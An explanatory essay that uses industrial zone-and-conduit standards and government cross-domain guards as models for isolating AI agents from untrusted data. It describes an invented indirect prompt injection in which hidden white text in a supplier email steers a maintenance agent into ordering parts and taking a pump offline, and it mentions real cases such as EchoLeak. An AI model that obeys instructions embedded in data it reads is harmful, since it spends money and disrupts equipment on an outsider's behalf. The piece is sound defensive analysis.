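# Industrial Zones and Conduits and Government Cross-Domain Guards as Models for Separating AI Agents

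## What do plants, classified networks and AI agents have in common?

Industrial control systems, classified networks and AI agents all need data from sources their owners do not trust. Industrial control systems run the pumps, valves and turbines of waterworks, refineries and power stations, and a waterworks has to take in software updates from the pump manufacturer. Classified networks hold a government's secrets, but an intelligence analyst using one wants photographs and reports from the open internet. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or ordering systems, and an agent that handles purchasing has to read what suppliers write. Some of this data may carry an attack, but owners let it in because cutting the connection would remove most of the system's usefulness.

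Industrial plants and governments have dealt with this problem for decades. Many plants follow IEC 62443, a family of international standards under which engineers group equipment with the same security requirements into zones and control the conduits, the communication paths between zones. Governments connect networks of different trust levels through a guard, a device that checks each message and passes, changes or blocks it. People who build AI agents are newer to the problem. Their version, prompt injection, got its name only in 2022 and comes from the way a language model takes in text.

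### One stream of text

In ordinary software, the programmer fixes the order of operations in advance, and outside data is supposed to pass through without changing that order. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent starts from a goal and chooses its steps as it goes. Each tool result helps determine the next action.

Before the model makes each choice, the software around it assembles a text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, divides this text into a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and stored memories. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and produces one token at a time until it has written an answer or a request to use a tool. Other software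 carries out the request.

Developers do label the parts, and AI companies train their models to rank the labels. The system prompt ranks near the top, and retrieved documents rank at the bottom and should have no authority. But this ranking is learned, and an attacker can write text that looks as if it came from a higher rank. Such imitation is one of the six classes of attack in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy.

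Suppose a water utility gives its maintenance department an agent. The agent reads emails and equipment manuals from suppliers, checks the stock records, orders parts, and files the work orders that send technicians out to pumps and valves. Anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox, and outside firms write the manuals, so both count as untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the user's control could have written or altered. Ordering a part and filing a work order are privileged actions because they have real effects, such as spending the utility's money or having a technician shut down a pump. The stock records are harder to classify because the utility keeps them, but some entries come straight from suppliers' delivery notes.

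An engineer asks the agent when the new seal for pump 4 will arrive. The agent searches the mailbox and opens a message, apparently from the supplier, that gives a delivery date. Below the date, the message also has a paragraph in white text on a white background stating that the manufacturer has recalled these seals, with instructions to order forty replacement kits from a named vendor and file a work order to take pump 4 out of service today. An engineer who opened the email would see only the date, but the model receives the hidden text too. If the agent treats that text as part of its job, it places the order and files the work order with permissions the utility gave it, so the attacker needs no stolen password or conventional software bug.

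In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent will read as data, and the model follows them. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions to the agent.

The invented email has real counterparts. Damianakis and Psounis list EchoLeak, a flaw that could let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything, an attack that ran code through GitHub Copilot, and another that took over a user's account through an AI-driven browser. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections. That is about one in 100,000, so most of what an agent reads is harmless, but an attacker who knows the address of the utility's maintenance mailbox can send an injection there directly.

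### Why the database cure does not transfer

Many security professionals recognise this problem from SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL into the name field can then extract the database's contents. Parameterised queries are a thorough remedy. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends the text separately, so the database engine never interprets it as a command.

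The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the agency on 8 December 2025, explains that the remedy for SQL injection works because a database already handles commands and values differently, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which passages are data, or add a detector for suspicious text, but these measures all try to impose a distinction that the model itself doesn't make. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same attack without limit.

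So David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one and concludes that designers should assume the confusion will happen and limit the damage. For the water utility, this means asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the ordering system, because a successful injection gives them roughly that. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier cannot place orders in the utility's name, so an agent reading the supplier's email should not be able to either.

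David C hedged the central claim, writing that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He argued from how models work and offered no proof or measurements.

### Does the assessment still stand?

The best evidence against the need to separate AI agents is that models have become much harder to fool. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figures for that model, which are 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads email. If it means that roughly 3 attacks in 100 get through, and if every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 24 emails. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer. This error rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but it is poor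 when the model's resistance is the only thing preventing a stranger from controlling a pump.

Other results support this. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in the result. More training does not reliably help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Damianakis and Psounis, writing in October 2026, found broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable", and they count OpenAI among those who have said so publicly. The NCSC has not softened its position either. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger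 Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that after several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC told organisations in August not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) now also makes the argument mathematically. It starts from the first thing a model does with a text, which is to turn each token into a list of numbers, using one table for the whole text. The word "order" therefore gets the same numbers in the engineer's request and in the supplier's email, with no tag to record where it came from. Later layers of the model mix in position and context, so the two lists of numbers could diverge again, and the question is by how much.

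Pant and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, TV. It is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of internal states, and 1 when the states never overlap. Given equal amounts of both kinds of text, even the best possible detector that looks at those states will mistake one for the other with probability

½ × (1 − TV).

At a TV of 0.98, that is one mistake in a hundred, and it falls to zero only at a TV of exactly 1. The paper uses this result and two further steps to prove that no mechanism working purely inside such a model can guarantee that irrelevant changes in a text's encoding, such as a switch to base64 or a string of meaningless characters at the end, will never change what the model authorises.

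The result is limited because Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the states overlap in the later layers, where a model settles on its actions. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show how often failures occur. The theorem is useful because of the designs it does not cover, including one that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders and one that leaves the decision on each tool call to a policy engine outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the SQL comparison. It argues that a parser can tell a command from a value in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but natural language has no grammar that would do this, so the separation has to come from outside the model. Plants and governments have likewise always put the separation outside the systems they are separating.

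### Secrets and sabotage

A boundary can protect confidentiality, by keeping secrets from people who should not have them, and integrity, by preventing untrusted data or programs from corrupting the ones that matter. The US military paid for early formal models of both in the 1970s, and these models still shape how engineers think about connected systems.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) deals with secrecy and defines a compromise as unauthorised access to information. In the Bell-LaPadula model, every program and every file has a level, such as Confidential or Secret. A program may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own, and may write to a file only if the file's level is no lower. The ban on writing to lower levels guards against malicious software. An officer with Secret clearance can be trusted to write a harmless memo, but a program the officer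 runs could contain hidden code that legally reads secret files and copies them somewhere public. The ban stops information from moving to a lower level even when nobody can vouch for the program.

Ken Biba reversed the model's rules to protect integrity instead of secrecy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for the US Air Force, uses the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many kinds of users may read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because the army's logistics depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gave programs and files a separate integrity level, based on the damage that sabotage would do. Under the strict form of his model, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity.

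Bell and LaPadula's rules alone would not protect pump 4. The supplier's email is not secret, so an agent that opens it is reading down, which their model allows without restriction. Biba's model forbids that step. But if a system enforces both models and uses the same levels for secrecy and integrity, each program can exchange data only with its own level, which is nearly the same as disconnecting the levels from each other.

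Biba also described a gentler variant, the low-water mark. Here a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

new level = min(program's level, level of the data it reads).

The maintenance agent would start at the engineer's level, drop to the supplier's level when it opened an email, and no longer be able to order parts. David C recommended nearly the same rule for language models 48 years after Biba's 1977 report. Biba criticized the rule's "rather disagreeable behavior" because the level never rises again, so a program can lock itself out of its own work and must be restarted to regain access.

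Integrity also covers an attack that the term "prompt injection" leaves out. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number. Even if the invoice contains no instructions and the agent does what its user asked, the money goes to the attacker. If the agent stores the account details, the theft can happen later, when someone asks it to pay. At the water utility, a wrong part number in a manual would do similar harm. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent any of this, because the false number is data. Biba listed the supply of false data as a threat in 1977.

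Classified networks exist mainly to protect confidentiality. Their operators also worry about malicious files coming in, but their main concern is secrets leaking from the high side, the more trusted network, to the low side. A plant mostly needs integrity. An outsider who can change the pressure in a water main may burst the pipe, but gains little from just knowing the pressure. Plant operators therefore tend to worry less about readings going out than about commands coming in.

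The maintenance agent resembles the plant in this respect, because the utility mainly fears a false order or work order. But an agent that can read private files and send email can also leak secrets. In a case like EchoLeak, the attacker first uses text to take control of the agent, which is a failure of integrity, and the agent then sends the secrets out.

So the utility has good reason to study both traditions. It could put the mailbox and the ordering system in separate zones, with a guard on the path between them. However, much of the older practice was developed for traffic that engineers can specify in advance, such as a pressure reading that must be a number within a known range. A supplier's email can contain any text, and the agent is useful because it can handle that. Which plant and government practices would also work for such an agent, and which depend on conditions it lacks?

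## How does IEC 62443 divide a plant into zones and conduits?

The ISA99 committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineers' association, develops the IEC 62443 series with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body in Geneva. The two organisations publish matching versions. Under the series, a control system includes the operators, maintenance procedures and company policies as well as the machines, because any of these can affect whether the plant runs safely.

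Part 1-1 of IEC 62443 sets out the concepts, Part 3-2 gives a procedure for assessing risk and dividing a plant, and Part 3-3 lists the technical requirements for the divided system. According to Control's *IEC 62443 and zero trust*, ISA99 introduced zones and conduits in 2007 and Part 3-3 dates from 2013. Part 3-2 followed in 2020. Belliardi (2026) reported in May that a new edition of Part 1-1 was under development.

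### Layers and zones

Cisco's guide *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024) explains that IEC 62443 starts from the layers of the Purdue model and then segments them according to a risk assessment. This older model took shape at Purdue University in the early 1990s and sorts a plant's equipment into layers by function. Level 0 holds sensors and valves, Level 1 the controllers that read the sensors and move the valves, Level 2 the screens from which operators supervise an area, Level 3 the systems that run the whole site, and Level 4 business systems such as purchasing and billing.

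The assessment is necessary because a device's function doesn't fully show how much protection it needs. A controller that runs a pump and a safety controller that cuts the pump's power in an emergency both belong to Level 1. If an attacker who took over the pump controller could also reach the safety controller, the emergency stop might fail when the operators needed it.

IEC 62443 defines zones by their security requirements, and each zone has a clear border. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 3-2* (2020) defines a channel as a single communication link between assets. A conduit is a group of channels with common security requirements that connects two or more zones. For example, the main cable and the backup radio link between two zones can form one conduit under one set of rules.

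Maximillian Kon, who runs the company WisePlant, writes in ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* that many professionals misunderstand these terms. Kon describes a conduit as a group of assets dedicated to communication. These assets include switches and cables, which need protection themselves. Under Kon's working rules, a zone may contain smaller zones, but a conduit may not contain smaller conduits or pass through more than one zone. An engineer who follows these rules cannot draw the whole path from the office network to a pump as one conduit with a single check at the start.

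### The procedure, step by step

Part 3-2 has seven groups of requirements, which the owner works through in order. Suppose the water utility applies them to the station that houses pump 4. Four pumps lift water into a hilltop reservoir. A controller starts and stops the pumps, an operator watches the readings on a screen, and a historian (a database for measurements) stores the readings. A separate safety controller cuts the power if the pressure in the water main climbs too high.

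The utility first defines the system under consideration by drawing its border and finding every point of access. The engineers discover a mobile modem that the pump manufacturer had installed for remote support but nobody had added to the drawings.

Next they make an initial risk assessment by working out the worst that could happen if an attacker interfered with the system and no defence stopped it. At this station, an attacker might burst the main, flood a road and leave a district without water.

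The engineers then partition the system. Two separations are compulsory, as the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), a guide for plant owners, sets out. Business systems must be in different zones from control systems, and safety equipment must be in different zones from everything else. If an owner cannot separate the safety equipment, the entire zone around it counts as a safety zone and has to meet the stricter requirements. Part 3-2 also recommends separate zones for three kinds of device:

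- temporarily connected devices, such as a technician's laptop or a USB stick, which may have been on other networks the day before;
- wireless devices, whose signals do not stop at the fence;
- devices that connect through an external network, such as the manufacturer's support computer at the other end of the modem.

After drawing the first partition, the utility compares the initial risk with the risk it will tolerate. The risk of a burst main is far above that level, so the utility must then assess each zone and conduit in detail.

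The detailed assessment is the longest step, with thirteen requirements. For each zone and conduit, the engineers list the threats and known vulnerabilities, then estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. Many companies read the risk off a matrix of likelihood against consequence. One threat here is that a thief steals the manufacturer's password and comes in through the modem. The engineers first rate this risk without counting any defences and set a target security level for the zone or conduit. They then count existing defences, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens under high pressure whatever the computers do. If the remaining risk is still too high, the utility must add measures, pass the risk on, for example to an insurer, or accept it.

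The detailed assessment often changes the initial segmentation, which follows the simple separation rules. Kon considers the later segmentation better and warns that many people stop at the initial one.

The utility documents the results in a cybersecurity requirements specification, which contains drawings of all zones and conduits, lists the zone or conduit each asset belongs to, and records the expected threats, the tolerable risk and the necessary defences. Finally, the managers responsible for the station review and approve the assessment. Part 3-2 requires this because the specialists who run such assessments usually have no authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf.

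### Security levels

The target that the engineers set during the detailed assessment comes from a scale based on the attacker. Cisco lists the levels as follows:

| Level | What the zone or conduit should withstand |
|---|---|
| 0 | No specific protection necessary |
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to the field and moderate motivation |
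| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

Part 3-3 lists what a system must be able to do at each level. At level 1, for instance, it must identify and authenticate its human users, though a shift of operators may share an account. At level 2, each person must have a unique identity. At level 3, anyone who logs in over an untrusted network also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device, and at level 4 everyone needs one on every network.

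The series uses the same scale in three ways. A target level is the level set in the risk assessment, a capability level is what a product or system can provide when properly configured, and an achieved level is what the finished zone provides in operation. The station's old pump controller might accept only one shared password, which gives it a capability of 1 for identifying users, while its zone has a target of 2. The utility could replace the controller, or compensate by locking it in a room and requiring technicians to reach it through a computer where they log in under their own names. IEC 62443 allows such compensating measures because plant equipment often outlives its manufacturer's support.

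Level 3 means that a system has the functions that IEC 62443 specifies as appropriate against a moderately resourced attacker. It does not guarantee that such an attacker will fail, or establish what share of attempts would fail.

Nor does a zone have just one level. Part 3-3 sorts its requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements, and the owner can choose a level for each:

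1. Identification and authentication control (IAC) establishes who or what is connecting.
2. Use control (UC) limits what they may do.
3. System integrity (SI) protects programs, commands and data from unauthorised change.
4. Data confidentiality (DC) keeps information from people who should not have it.
5. Restricted data flow (RDF) divides the network and controls what crosses the borders.
6. Timely response to events (TRE) covers logs, monitoring and reaction to breaches.
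7. Resource availability (RA) keeps the system running under overload, attack or power failure.

A target is therefore a vector of seven numbers. For the station's control zone it might be

SL-T = (2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3),

in the order of the list. The 1 is for confidentiality, which matters little here, and the 3 for integrity reflects what a false command could do to the main. A single level of 3 for everything would make the utility spend money on hiding pressure readings.

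### The station's zones

The utility has four zones. A data-exchange zone between the business and control zones lets both sides leave and collect data without connecting to each other. Network engineers call this a demilitarised zone (DMZ). The numbers below are invented for this example, and another utility could justify different ones.

| Zone | Equipment | IAC | UC | SI | DC | RDF | TRE | RA |
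|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Email, purchasing, customer accounts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data exchange | Copy of the historian, file server | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Control | Pump controller, operator's screen, historian | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety | Pressure sensors, safety controller | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The business zone's highest number is for confidentiality because the zone holds customers' records. The safety zone's 4 for restricted data flow means its network must be capable of physical and logical isolation from less critical control networks. The safety controller has its own sensors and its own switch for the pumps' power, so it can work without a network.

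Conduits also get targets. The one between the control and data-exchange zones has a 3 for restricted data flow, the same as the control zone, since a weaker conduit would undermine it. The utility allows three kinds of message:

| Message | Direction | What the boundary device accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Out of the control zone | A pump number from 1 to 4, a time, a pressure from 0 to 16 bar and a flow |
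| Alarm | Out of the control zone | One of sixty numbered codes, a pump number and a time |
| Demand forecast | Into the control zone, once a day | Exactly 24 whole numbers from 0 to 900, the cubic metres of water expected in each hour |

The device blocks everything else. A computer in the control zone collects the forecast from the data-exchange zone, where no machine is allowed to open a connection into the control zone. The operator sees the forecast on the screen and decides whether to change the pumping schedule.

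An attacker who controls the business zone can fit only about 236 bits of information into the forecast, roughly the size of thirty characters of plain text, and the control software treats them only as quantities of water. But the attacker can still send 24 believable, false numbers, and an operator who trusts them might let the reservoir run low overnight. The boundary device cannot detect this because each number is within range. Biba described this false-data problem in 1977, and the station needs other defences against it, such as an alarm on the reservoir's actual water level.

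### What restricted data flow requires

The conduit's rules put into practice the four system requirements, or SRs, that Part 3-3 groups under restricted data flow.

SR 5.1 covers segmentation. At level 1, the control network must be logically separate from other networks, but it may share cables and switches with them if the switches keep the traffic apart. Level 2 adds physical separation, which means separate equipment. From level 3, the control network must also be able to provide its own network services, so that it can keep working without an office server.

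SR 5.2 requires a system to monitor and control communication across zone borders at every security level. From level 2, the border must deny all traffic except what the owner has specifically allowed. From level 3, the system must also be able to cut off all outside communication, known as island mode, and to block all traffic if the boundary device fails. Losing the connection could be dangerous in a plant that depends on it, so Part 3-3 also protects what it calls essential functions. The ISA Security Compliance Institute lists these as the safety functions, control of the equipment, and the operator's ability to see and operate it. If the station's boundary device fails, the utility loses its forecast and remote readings, but the pumps keep running and the operator can still stop them.

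SR 5.4 requires the system to support partitioning applications and services by criticality, so a zone boundary can also separate two programs.

### Why SR 5.3 keeps email out

SR 5.3 matters most for a comparison with AI agents. It requires a control system to "provide the capability to prevent" general-purpose person-to-person messages from arriving from users or systems outside it. Email and social media are the typical examples. The requirement applies from level 1, so it covers even a plant that needs protection only against accidents. At levels 3 and 4, the system must also be able to prevent such messages from leaving.

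At the lower levels, the standard's explanation allows outgoing messages that carry alerts or other computer-generated information, if users cannot attach files or add their own information. The station's data-exchange zone, which is at level 2 for restricted data flow, could email an alarm to the engineer on call but could not receive the engineer's reply. The control zone, at level 3, would send only the numbered alarm code.

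An owner can meet SR 5.3 without examining messages. CIP, a project that supplies a Linux platform for industrial devices, leaves the matching device requirement to its users and suggests that they block the network ports that messaging applications use. A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive incoming traffic. The block applies whatever an email says, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the message, and David C's objection to phrase filters does not apply.

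The standard's explanation for the ban is that people mostly use such messages for private purposes unrelated to running the plant, and that the messages can introduce security risks. The ban is not evidence of foresight about prompt injection. A ban causes little disruption when the control system has no use for email.

SR 5.3 also leaves gaps. It requires only that the system be able to block messages, so an owner must still turn the block on. It allows people inside the control system to message one another. Blocking ports may miss email opened in a web browser, because it uses the same port as other web traffic. Free text can also cross a border inside a permitted message. If the utility added a comment field to its demand forecast, anyone who could edit the forecast could write to the operator. The conduit's narrow message formats close this last gap, which a ban on email alone would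 leave open.

Plants still need information that arrives as free text. When a supplier emails that a batch of seals is faulty, the message reaches the business zone, where an engineer reads it, perhaps phones the supplier, and files a work order under their own name. IEC 62443 keeps the email away from the pumps and leaves a person to decide how to respond. The maintenance agent would take over much of this work.

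### Stricter advice from January 2026

In January 2026, the NCSC issued *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, produced with partners from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The document recommends the zone and conduit model and describes what a well-protected connection should look like. It goes further than Part 3-3 on several points.

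Under the NCSC's guidance, each connection to the pumping station should have a written business case before anyone changes the cabling. It should state why the plant needs the connection, what a compromise could do and which senior person owns the risk. The manufacturer's modem would probably not pass this review. In its place, the NCSC recommends a broker, a secure gateway in the buffer zone that outside firms connect to and that relays their sessions to the equipment. All suppliers should share this one well-defended route, and the utility should open it only for as long as a supplier needs it.

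The agencies also want every connection to start from inside the plant, so that the control network has no entry point exposed to outsiders. The station's conduit already works this way. But once a connection is open, data can travel over it in both directions, so the control zone may still collect a forecast that an outsider has altered. The NCSC therefore adds that traffic should flow only outwards where possible. For example, the plant should send a copy of its historian one way into the buffer zone, and business systems should query the copy. For high-risk sites, the agencies suggest enforcing the direction in hardware with a data diode.

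Where data must come in, the boundary should check it against a schema, a precise description of the permitted structure and values, and accept only what fits. An attacker could hide a file in a field using base64, which represents any file as ordinary characters, and a check that only confirmed the characters were valid would miss it. The NCSC therefore recommends decoding the field and checking what is inside. It also recommends devices that can interpret industrial commands, because a command to read a pressure and a command to change it may travel over the same connection.

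The separation of duties places the strongest limit on outside instructions. Monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment; the agencies want them "to observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". By this standard, whether a message is information or a command depends on what the receiving system does with it. The utility may show the demand forecast to its operator, but if the pump controller automatically applied the same 24 numbers in the same format, the business zone would in effect be setting the pumps' schedule.

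To prepare for failure, the NCSC also asks plants to log all connections and look for unusual traffic, which is easier to spot in a plant than in an office because machines repeat the same few commands. Plants should still block commands they never use. Each site needs a tested plan for isolating itself. A station with well-separated conduits could cut off one compromised supplier and keep the others, while a site with a single undivided network may have to disconnect everything.

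The agencies give no figures for how much any of these measures reduces risk. They call the measures "goals rather than minimum requirements" because many plants run equipment too old to support them.

### What the owner decides

IEC 62443 is a standard, not a law, and it binds a plant when a regulator, a customer or a contract requires it, or when the owner wants a certificate. An owner who claims to follow Part 3-2 must complete the whole procedure, which includes keeping business and safety systems in separate zones, setting a target for each zone and conduit that needs a detailed assessment, and getting management's approval.

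The owner still makes most of the important choices. Part 3-2 includes sample risk matrices but does not prescribe a method for rating risk. The owner decides how much risk is tolerable, how many zones to draw, which security levels to aim for and whether to follow the recommendations on laptops, wireless devices and external connections. ISA justifies this freedom in the introduction to Part 3-2, writing that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system because threats, vulnerabilities and tolerance for risk differ from plant to plant.

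The argument is sound for an industry that includes both village waterworks and oil refineries, but as a result an outsider can learn less from conformity. Two utilities with identical stations could set different targets and both conform. A neighbour who wants to know how well the pumps are protected would have to read the targets and the reasons for them.

Owners can also choose what equipment to put at the border. Part 3-3 mentions routers, firewalls, one-way gateways and guards as suitable, and these differ greatly in how closely they inspect a message. A simple router may check only a message's source and destination, while a guard can take the message apart and examine its contents.

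## How does a cross-domain guard control what passes between networks?

Governments developed guards for networks where one bad message could expose a country's secrets or give a foreign intelligence service access. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, from Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, explains how these guards work (Australian Signals Directorate, 2019, last updated October 2021).

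### Domains and sides

A security domain is a system, or a group of systems, that one organisation controls under a single security policy. The policy determines how secret the contents are, who may see them and how people must handle them. A department's SECRET network and its everyday office network are separate domains, and so are the SECRET networks of two departments. The Australian Signals Directorate counts two SECRET networks in one department as separate domains if one holds information for Australians only and the other holds information that may go to allies. The internet is also a domain, although it has no security policy.

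The high side is the more trusted of two connected domains and usually has the higher classification. If both have the same classification, the owner of the connecting equipment treats its own domain as the high side. The terms "high side" and "low side" fit secrecy best. At the water utility's pumping station, the control zone holds almost nothing secret, yet it is the side that needs protection. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that high trust and high sensitivity may not go together in critical infrastructure.

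A cross-domain solution is an assured system that controls all data passing between domains with different levels of trust. "Assured" means that the owner has good evidence, from the design and from testing, that the system works as intended. The guard is the part that checks messages. A guard alone may lack some of the protections of a complete solution, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

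Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing to lower levels would forbid half of this traffic, but an intelligence service must share information to be useful. *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (Loughry, 2014) therefore describes cross-domain solutions as machines for making necessary exceptions to the security policy reliably and securely.

Some cross-domain solutions, called access solutions, move no files. They show a user several domains on one screen and pass only keystrokes and images. An analyst at a high-side computer can use one to view a low-side desktop. The Australian Signals Directorate rules out the reverse for classified systems, because a compromised low-side computer could copy the secrets on its screen and send its own commands to the high side.

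### Stricter than a gateway

Most organisations protect the border of their network with a gateway such as a firewall. The Australian Signals Directorate compares gateways with cross-domain solutions on several points:

| | Ordinary gateway | Cross-domain solution |
|---|---|---|
| Domains it connects | Usually of equal trust | Of different trust |
| What it controls | Network connections | Individual transactions between applications |
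| What it filters | Network protocols, sometimes application protocols | The content that applications exchange |
| Services it allows | Many | Few |
| The sender's connection | Usually continues through the border | Ends at the border |
| Construction | Usually one commercial device | Several trusted subsystems, often custom-built |

The difference in the second row matters most. A gateway might allow a coastguard's server to connect to a navy's server, and the two machines could then exchange almost anything. A cross-domain solution would allow only one kind of transaction, such as delivering a ship's position, and would examine every delivery.

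Agencies don't use such equipment everywhere because it is expensive to build and run. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025), the rules for cross-domain solutions apply when at least one of the connected domains is SECRET or TOP SECRET. Any gateway also takes on the highest classification of the domains it connects, so staff must protect a device between an office network and a SECRET network as SECRET equipment.

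### A ship's position enters a SECRET network

Suppose the coastguard collects position reports from merchant ships, and the navy wants them on its SECRET network. The two organisations agree on a fixed format with five fields: a nine-digit ship number, a time, a latitude, a longitude and a speed. Real ship-tracking messages can also include a destination typed by the crew, but the navy leaves it out because it is free text.

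The guard first checks who is sending the report. Its outer server accepts connections only from the coastguard's server, which must prove its identity with a cryptographic certificate. The guard also checks the report's provenance, meaning where it originated and whether anyone has altered it since. A digital signature from the coastguard's tracking system can show both.

The next step is the protocol break. Computers wrap a message in several layers of addressing and control information before sending it, and the receiving machine has to interpret every layer. A malformed layer can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it before any filter checks the message. The guard therefore never forwards the coastguard's network packets. The outer server ends the connection, unwraps the report and discards the wrapping. Later components build new packets to carry the report.

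The guard then transforms the report, which the coastguard's software may have written in a flexible format with optional fields, comments and several ways of expressing a date. The guard extracts the five values and writes a new message containing only those values, always in the same order and at the same length.

A separate component checks the new message against a schema. The ship number must have exactly nine digits, the latitude must lie between −90 and 90 degrees, and the speed might have a limit of 60 knots. Transformation comes first because a program that only has to check five numbers of fixed length can be very small, which gives an attacker fewer mistakes to exploit.

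The report now crosses a data diode, which is often an optical fibre with a light transmitter on the low side and only a receiver on the high side. No software fault or stolen password can make the receiver send light back. Most internet connections use TCP, a protocol in which the receiving computer confirms what has arrived, but those confirmations cannot travel back through a diode. The guard therefore switches to a protocol such as UDP, which sends data without waiting for a reply. The sender cannot tell whether a report got through, so engineers may number the messages or send each one twice.

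A diode that points inwards prevents malware on the high side from sending secrets out along the same path. But it doesn't inspect the data it carries, so it would let in malware as well as ship reports. The guard therefore has filters around the diode, usually on both sides.

The guard monitors the size, number and type of messages. If the coastguard normally sends 2,000 reports an hour and suddenly sends 20,000, the guard raises an alarm or blocks the flow, even if every report fits the schema. Reports at an unusual hour or from an unknown source can trigger the same response, since they may mean someone has compromised the coastguard's systems.

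The guard also keeps an audit record of what arrived, what each filter decided and whether anyone changed the guard's settings. The Australian Signals Directorate wants users on the high side to know that data received through the guard came from outside their domain and may be unsafe. For example, an officer looking at the map should be able to tell the coastguard's reports from the navy's own observations.

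None of these stages can verify the ship's reported position. Merchant ships broadcast their own positions, so a smuggler can broadcast a false one. The coastguard would unknowingly sign a report containing it, and the guard would pass the report, just as the pumping station's boundary device would pass a false demand forecast. The navy would have to detect the false position by comparing the report with radar.

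### Why exports take another path

Suppose the navy also sends sightings of civilian ships back to the coastguard. A good cross-domain solution has a physically separate path for them, with its own diode and filters. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells such equipment, recommends separate flows for import and export, with hardware enforcing the direction of each.

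The two paths need different checks because a bad import can damage the high side's systems or corrupt its data, while a bad export gives away a secret. Logiq's *What is IMPEX?* points out that a file can be technically clean and still be unacceptable to release. For example, a virus scanner would not flag a list of intelligence agents' names.

The navy's record of a sighting might identify the sensor that made it and give a position accurate to eleven metres. A foreign navy could use either detail to judge how good the sensors are. The export filter therefore deletes the sensor field and rounds the position to about a kilometre. It also checks the message's classification field and blocks the message if the coastguard's network is not cleared for that classification. For less regular material, such as a written report, the owner may require a person to approve the release.

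Separate import and export paths also make it harder to combine an attack that brings malware in with one that takes secrets out. An attacker on the low side may send malware into the high side to collect secrets and send them back. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed the same kind of attack, with text in place of malware. If imports and exports shared a two-way connection, the malware could hide secrets in the replies to incoming messages. A diode on the import path prevents replies, so the secrets would have to leave through the export filters, which are designed to detect them.

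### What transformation removes and what it keeps

Ship reports are simple, but governments also need to import photographs, spreadsheets and letters. These formats are so complicated that no filter can detect every harmful file. Transformation avoids the need to detect them by replacing each file with a new one that has the same meaning but different bytes. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the new file as semantically equivalent to the original but syntactically different.

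The process has two halves. A reader takes the incoming file *x* and extracts the information that people on the high side need. A writer then makes a new file from that information and nothing else:

T(*x*) = write(read(*x*)).

If the reader extracts the same information from two files, the transformation produces the same output, whatever else the files contain. An attack can therefore pass through a correctly working transformation only as part of the extracted information.

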